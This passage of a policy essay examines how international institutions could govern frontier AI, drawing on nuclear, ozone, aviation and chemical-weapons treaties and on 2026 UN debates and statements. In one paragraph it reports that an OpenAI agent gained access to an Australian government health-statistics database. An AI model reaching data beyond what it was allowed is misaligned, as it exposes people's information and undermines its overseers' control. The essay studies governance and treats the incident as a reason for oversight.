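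Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz cite a warning by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison that companies competing for an advantage may undervalue national interests. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), which includes expert studies of ICAO and the IAEA, instead concludes from private leadership that industry standards should support national and international rules. Microsoft has an obvious stake in that conclusion. Still, the ozone and aviation agreements show that treaties can reach private firms through national law, as long as each government is willing and able to regulate its own firms.

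The ozone treaty's adjustable schedule suits a fast-moving technology better than a fixed text would, but even its pace may be too slow for AI. The CFC-11 breach went on for about five years before scientists reported it, and six years passed between the discoveries in Iraq and the Additional Protocol, whereas developers release new frontier models every few months.

A breach of an AI agreement would also be harder to detect from abroad than the CFC-11 breach was. A station in Japan can sample air from China, but a secret training run releases nothing comparable for a neighbour to measure, so verifiers depend more on access to sites and on records of chips. Advanced AI is also harder to replace. A foam factory that gives up CFC-11 can use another gas and sell much the same product, whereas a company that gives up a more capable model loses the capability itself, and a government may fear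 losing a military advantage.

For the same reason, aviation's penalty might be a weaker deterrent in AI. Governments could close their markets to a developer that ignored agreed standards, or block chip sales to it, much as they restrict flights from a badly supervised country. That would hurt a company that wanted foreign customers, but it would do little to stop people abroad from using a model they had already downloaded, or to deter a state that expected a decisive lead. Thailand, by contrast, wanted its airlines to fly to Tokyo and had no strategic advantage to gain from lax supervision.

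The older agreements offer little guidance on how to end a temporary limit. Finke examined eight treaties or treaty regimes, including those on biological weapons, nuclear non-proliferation and ozone, and found that none sets out criteria for ending the whole agreement. States have little reason to want biological weapons or CFCs back, but many supporters of a limit on AI expect to relax it once developers can build more capable systems safely. Finke recommends a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit. States could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, and Finke suggests four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has yet taken to build a frontier data centre.

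## Which bodies could perform the functions, and who would join

The new organisation that Finke recommends is one of several options for performing the four functions. Governments could give all four to a single agency, create separate bodies for different functions, or rely on a loose network of mostly existing organisations. The choice affects how soon work can start, who will accept the results, how well secrets are protected, and whether findings from one function reach the people who need them for the next.

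### Three arrangements

Under the first arrangement, one treaty organisation would assess risks, write standards, track developments and send inspectors. Ho and colleagues outlined four institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence on opportunities and risks, and the AI Safety Project would do technical research. An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance, while a Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to advanced systems. Their plan mainly separates research, which two bodies would share, from standard-setting, monitoring and verification, which one body would handle.

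The third arrangement is what the Carnegie Endowment calls a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with nobody in overall charge. Kerry and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution, also favour a network.

| | Single agency | Four institutions | Loose network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow to create, quick to act afterwards | Bodies without binding powers can start first | Can start at once, but binding decisions come slowly |
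| Legitimacy | High if most states join and have a real say | Each body can have the members its task needs | Depends on who can afford to attend |
| Secrecy | One security system, and one place to steal from | Sensitive evidence can stay in one body | Members share only what they choose |
| Handover | Direct, though colleagues may protect one another | By formal agreement | Voluntary, and easy to miss |

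President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and its statute took effect about three and a half years later, in July 1957. If training compute keeps doubling every six months, it will grow more than a hundredfold over a period of that length. By contrast, the international measurement network ran its first joint test the same month governments founded it.

Under a framework convention, states first sign a treaty with general aims and add detailed protocols later, as they did to protect the ozone layer in 1985 and 1987. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes such a convention for AI, partly on the grounds that governments may be unable to keep their own citizens safe without cooperating.

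The biological-weapons rule illustrates the handover problem. Suppose monitors find that a model trained with half the threshold compute gives more dangerous help than several larger models. In a single agency, one director can have researchers check the finding, tell the standard-writers to reconsider the threshold and send inspectors a new list of sites. Separate bodies need an agreement to share the model's scores, which are probably confidential. In a network, an institute can publish the finding, but nobody has a duty to act on it.

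Governments can combine the arrangements. A network is enough for joint tests and incident reports, since a member that drops out does little harm to the others. Inspectors need a legal right of entry, which a network cannot give them.

### Keeping assessors apart from rule-makers

Risk estimates are harder to protect from political pressure when they automatically trigger a rule. Suppose a treaty banned a type of training once experts put its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe above 5 per cent. A government whose companies would lose business would press for an estimate of 4 per cent, and one that wanted to hold back a rival would press for 6. If the experts only publish their estimate and politicians decide how to respond, both governments gain less by pressuring the experts.

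Assessors may also have to criticise the rules. In 1975 the United States made its National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, fully independent of the Department of Transportation, because the department's aviation regulator might share the blame for a crash. Similarly, if a model passed an agreed test and then helped someone make a pathogen, investigators employed by the body that wrote the test might have to fault their own employer.

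Promoting a technology similarly conflicts with policing it. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both until Congress voted to split it in 1974, after critics complained that it was too soft on the nuclear industry. The IAEA still both promotes nuclear technology and inspects it. Ho and colleagues reduce this conflict by putting access and standards in different institutions.

Separating researchers from standard-writers too much is also a problem, because researchers who never speak to standard-writers may not study the questions they need answered. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments put questions to the expert panels and the panels write their own answers. The UN's scientific panel on AI could answer a standards body's questions in the same way.

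### A smaller group for verification

Research benefits from a wide membership, since each country adds languages, patients and incidents that the others lack. But each extra government that sees inspection evidence could leak it. If each government had an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking the evidence in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 10 per cent with five governments, 55 per cent with 40 and 98 per cent with 190.

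Few countries have much to inspect. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the biggest sites. To keep track of new chips, the two countries would also need help from the places that make chips and chip-making machines, including Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

Argentina and Brazil, which had both done secret nuclear work, set up a two-country inspection agency in 1991. Each country's inspectors visit the other's sites. The IAEA also inspects both countries under a four-party agreement, which gives everyone else a reason to believe the results.

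Other countries would need a similar reassurance about an arrangement between the United States and China, because the two governments might agree to overlook risks that fell mostly on others. One answer is to let many states join without giving them all access to the evidence. Most states belong to the IAEA, but the agency keeps its detailed inspection records confidential and gives members its conclusions. An AI inspectorate could likewise show the evidence to a few governments and tell every member what it concluded and how confident it was.

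### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, a group of leaders led by Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, asked UN member states to consider a new institution. The statement and its signatories appear in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Reports disagree about how many countries signed the statement. The published list has 22 names, including two from Finland (the president and the prime minister) and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission, so it covers 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic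 of Finland, 2026), a press release, also gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. The statement remained open, so another country may have joined overnight, or Finland may have been counted twice.

The signatories ask companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They don't name a test, a passing score or a body to decide who is qualified. Because they address this to companies, it is unclear whether "mandatory" means a legal duty or a rule each company would set for itself.

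The signatories ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They want UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". "Enable" could mean sending inspectors or only helping members check one another. The signatories do not list monitoring among the institution's tasks, but someone would have to track capabilities closely to know when to convene states.

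The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September, as Stanciuc notes, so the signatories govern few of the companies they want to restrain. They do have some influence, because the Netherlands is home to ASML and the eight EU members on the list belong to a market of about 450 million people. Seven weeks later, France, Japan and the United Kingdom signed the Paris Declaration, which the French presidency published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration leaves open whether governments need any new mechanism.

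UN Secretary-General António Guterres has since asked for something similar. On 24 November, he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted a multilateral framework for managing risk, with independent oversight.

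### The Security Council meeting

Two days after the Call, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a meeting on frontier AI. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The table draws on Xinhua's account of what the four invited experts and executives wanted.

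| Speaker | Main requests | Functions involved |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel | A common definition of AI incidents, a shared reporting mechanism, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | Research, standard-setting, monitoring |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast incident reports, and secure channels for sharing threats | Standard-setting, monitoring |
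| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow agreements such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, systems to verify commitments, common tests, and notice of incidents that affect global security | Standard-setting, monitoring, verification |
| Clement Delangue, Hugging Face | Stronger global standards for disclosing incidents, mandatory sharing of full records of agents' actions, and more open-source AI | Standard-setting, monitoring |

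All four wanted better incident reporting, which makes it the easiest place to start. Only Amodei asked for a way to verify commitments. Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. That condition would be demanding if someone outside the company judged the evidence.

The executives' requests also suit their businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford tests that would strain a smaller rival's budget, and Hugging Face distributes open models. Even so, companies rarely ask for oversight of their most valuable product. Altman told the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

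Delangue objected to frightening, science-fiction accounts of AI. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the state of the technology to HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and to the dawn of the atomic age. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wants to use his country's G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards. The G20 is small enough to negotiate quickly and includes the United States, China and India, but it has no permanent staff to write standards or check compliance.

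When the UN Security Council discussed AI, Russia wanted each state to set its own controls and any dialogue to proceed by consensus among governments, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026). Liberia's ambassador argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it affects warfare, sovereignty and stability. The Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them. It could therefore act against a smaller country that broke an AI agreement, but not against either of the two leading AI powers.

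### American and Chinese positions

The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that worries about control of AI were not a reason "to pause its further development" or to place it under a "new global governance structure". ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) also quotes an offer to let American allies and partners "share in the benefits of this technology". Kratsios accepted international dialogue as long as it did not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation.

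President Donald Trump was blunter that week, calling AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*) and vowing that the United States would keep racing to become the undisputed leader in AI (Datoc, 2026, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*). Gold (2026) points out in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasts even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

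The US administration prefers partnerships with chosen countries and voluntary promises from companies, such as the accord in which six agreed to hire auditors. At the second summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group concerned with technology supply chains, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg urged governments to see AI as an opportunity rather than something to restrict. He argued that countries should specialise and trade with other free-market economies instead of building every part of the technology themselves, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). American officials have also objected that authoritarian governments could influence international bodies.

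These reasons matter more for some functions than for others. The fear of losing the lead is a serious objection to a shared compute limit, because China could catch up to the limit while American companies stayed at it, but it is a poor objection to a common form for incident reports. Companies can make voluntary promises in weeks and revise them when models change, but officials in Beijing have little reason to restrain Chinese companies in return for promises that American companies can drop.

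China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the UN Security Council that every country should be free to choose its AI technology, and warned against forming a "petty us-vs.-them clique" and against major powers seeking "digital hegemony". He called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", promoted open-source models, and wanted technology companies to submit to public regulation, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

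*Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. However, if a UN body acted only by consensus, China could block any inspection of its own laboratories. China also has commercial reasons for its position. Open models win foreign users for Chinese companies, and a rule against exclusive groups would weaken the export controls that keep advanced American chips out of China.

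In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. Li warned that a few countries and companies might otherwise keep AI to themselves. The organisation's announced aims were joint innovation, help for developing countries, and coordination of rules and technical standards. These cover parts of research and standard-setting, but not inspection.

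Direct talks on AI between China and the United States are modest. The two governments agreed in September on an AI incident channel, after a three-day summit in Washington, and they scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026). Xi said at the time that AI must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026).

The channel is a form of monitoring, and the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in June 1963 is a mildly encouraging precedent. They signed the nuclear test ban less than two months later. But the Cuban Missile Crisis had already frightened both governments, and it may explain the test ban better than the hotline does.

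The United States belongs to the measurement network and agreed to the incident channel, so it already accepts some joint research and monitoring. It mainly objects to bodies with authority over American companies. A proposal that began with shared test methods and incident reports would be more likely to win US support than one that began with an agency.

### What could make states join

Let *a* be what a state gains from access to models or computing power, *m* what it gains from access to members' markets, and *c* what it loses by joining, including secrets and slower development. Let *H* be the harm that a foreign AI accident would do to it, and Δ the fall in the chance of that accident *because this state joins*. Joining pays when

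*a* + *m* + Δ*H* ≥ *c*.

The table uses invented numbers, with *H* at 500.

| State | *a* | *m* | Δ*H* | *c* | Total gain and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI power that expects Δ to be 2 percentage points | 0 | 2 | 10 | 9 | 12, joins |
| The same power, expecting 0.5 points | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 9 | 4.5, stays out |
| Country without frontier developers, with access on offer | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 4, joins |
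| The same country, without the offer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1, stays out |

A leading power may gain a lot of safety by joining, because its rival will probably refuse to join without it. This gives it a reason to join only if it believes the danger is real. Most other countries have no frontier developers and get nearly the same protection whether they join or not, so they need something in return for joining.

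#### Access to models and compute

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections in exchange for a promise of help with peaceful nuclear technology, though many later complained that the help fell short. An AI agreement could similarly offer computing time or use of a strong model over the internet. Members could cut off a state's access to either if it broke the rules, which they could not do if the state had downloaded its own copy of the model.

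Open models weaken this incentive. A ministry that can download a capable Chinese model for free has less reason to accept monitoring in exchange for an American one. Access to computing power is a stronger incentive, because chips can't be downloaded as models can. But a country that ran its hospital services on foreign computers would depend on whoever controlled them, and might reasonably ask for notice and a right of appeal before being cut off.

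#### Market access

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so a country that wanted to keep buying them had a reason to join. Members of an AI agreement could refuse to sell advanced chips to non-members or to buy AI services from them. They could make such trade depend on whether the country had a competent regulator, much as ICAO audits national aviation authorities rather than airlines.

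This pressure works best on countries that depend on the members more than the reverse. Losing American chips or European customers would hurt most countries. A European ban would hurt the United States much less, because it has a huge market at home and could retaliate, and China is trying to make its own chips. Trade restrictions could therefore bring in every country except the United States and China, the two that matter most.

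#### Reciprocal inspection

A state may admit foreign inspectors in exchange for the right to send its own. The exchange is most attractive when both sides have similar things to hide and to discover. An American official might fear that Chinese inspectors would learn more from a leading laboratory than Americans would learn from theirs. Starting with chip counts would lessen the imbalance, since inspectors can't learn how to train a model from a serial number. Each side could choose the same number of sites from the other's list, and they could add more if the first visits went well.

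#### Fear of a rival's accident

A government that stops its own companies from taking risks is still exposed to the risks that others take. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed on the day of the Council meeting that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics. Australia had no part in building the agent, and its prime minister had signed the Call two days earlier.

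Fear can also keep states out of an agreement, because a government that thinks its rival is reckless and will not stop may want to reach powerful AI first. Research that makes the danger credible is therefore more likely to bring states into an agreement when they also see a way to check on each other.

### Countries without frontier developers

The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of the 194 speeches in September's General Debate at the UN mentioned AI, while only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. Access, control and accountability were common themes. Many of these countries worry that the leading powers will write rules to protect their own lead and present them as safety measures. A limit on who may train large models could preserve that lead, since the countries that already have such models would keep them.

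They also worry about being left with the risks. A country that only buys AI gets whatever faults the seller missed, and may have nobody able to investigate them. It cannot easily refuse a rule its suppliers have adopted.

China addresses these concerns more directly than the United States. It takes part in a UN Group of Friends on building AI capacity, where its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, argued that global governance must keep pace with the technology (Fu, 2026, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*). The Call's signatories also promised to avoid widening the gap in access, but set aside no money for this.

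Some remedies would cost little. An inspectorate run by a few powers could send its conclusions to every UN member, and any country harmed by an incident could have the right to request an inquiry. The states of a region could also share a testing centre. These measures would not ease the shortage of chips, which requires much larger investment. Without some of that investment, many governments will see a safety agreement as a way to keep them out.

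### The power of a strong agency

An effective inspectorate would know where the world's large clusters are, what each one is doing and where its security is weak. If the same agency could also halt training, a government that gained influence over it could stop its rivals' work while continuing its own. A joint laboratory that built the world's most capable model would tempt spies, thieves and ambitious directors even more. Xinhua reports that Bengio listed the concentration of power as one of three major threats from AI, alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

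Without an agency, power over advanced AI would still be concentrated. A few companies in two countries already decide what the strongest models can do and who may use them. Delangue described the biggest risk as the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else. The agency's critics therefore need to compare it with that situation, and its supporters need to show that they would not move the same power to an office that voters cannot influence.

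Treaty drafters can limit the power and information any one body holds. The IAEA can report a breach but leaves punishment to others, and an AI inspectorate could work the same way. It could keep no copies of models, delete detailed records after a fixed period and inspect only sites above a size set in the treaty. Courts or an appeals panel could review its decisions. Inspectors could come from several countries, serve limited terms and be barred from working for an AI developer soon afterwards.

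Voting rules matter too. If the parties to the Montreal Protocol cannot reach consensus on a faster schedule for phasing down a chemical, they need a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest, so neither group can impose a stricter schedule on the other. An AI agreement could require separate majorities of states with frontier developers and states without them, though this would also let either group block changes to an outdated threshold.

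Inspections need a different rule, because a suspect state should not be able to block them by delay. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can request an inspection of another at short notice. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council, or 31 members, vote against it within 12 hours. If inspections required approval by a simple majority, 21 members could stop one by voting no or abstaining. The three-quarters rule still protects a state from harassment, since a plainly abusive request should attract 31 objections. No member has requested such an inspection, so nobody knows how well the procedure would work between rivals.
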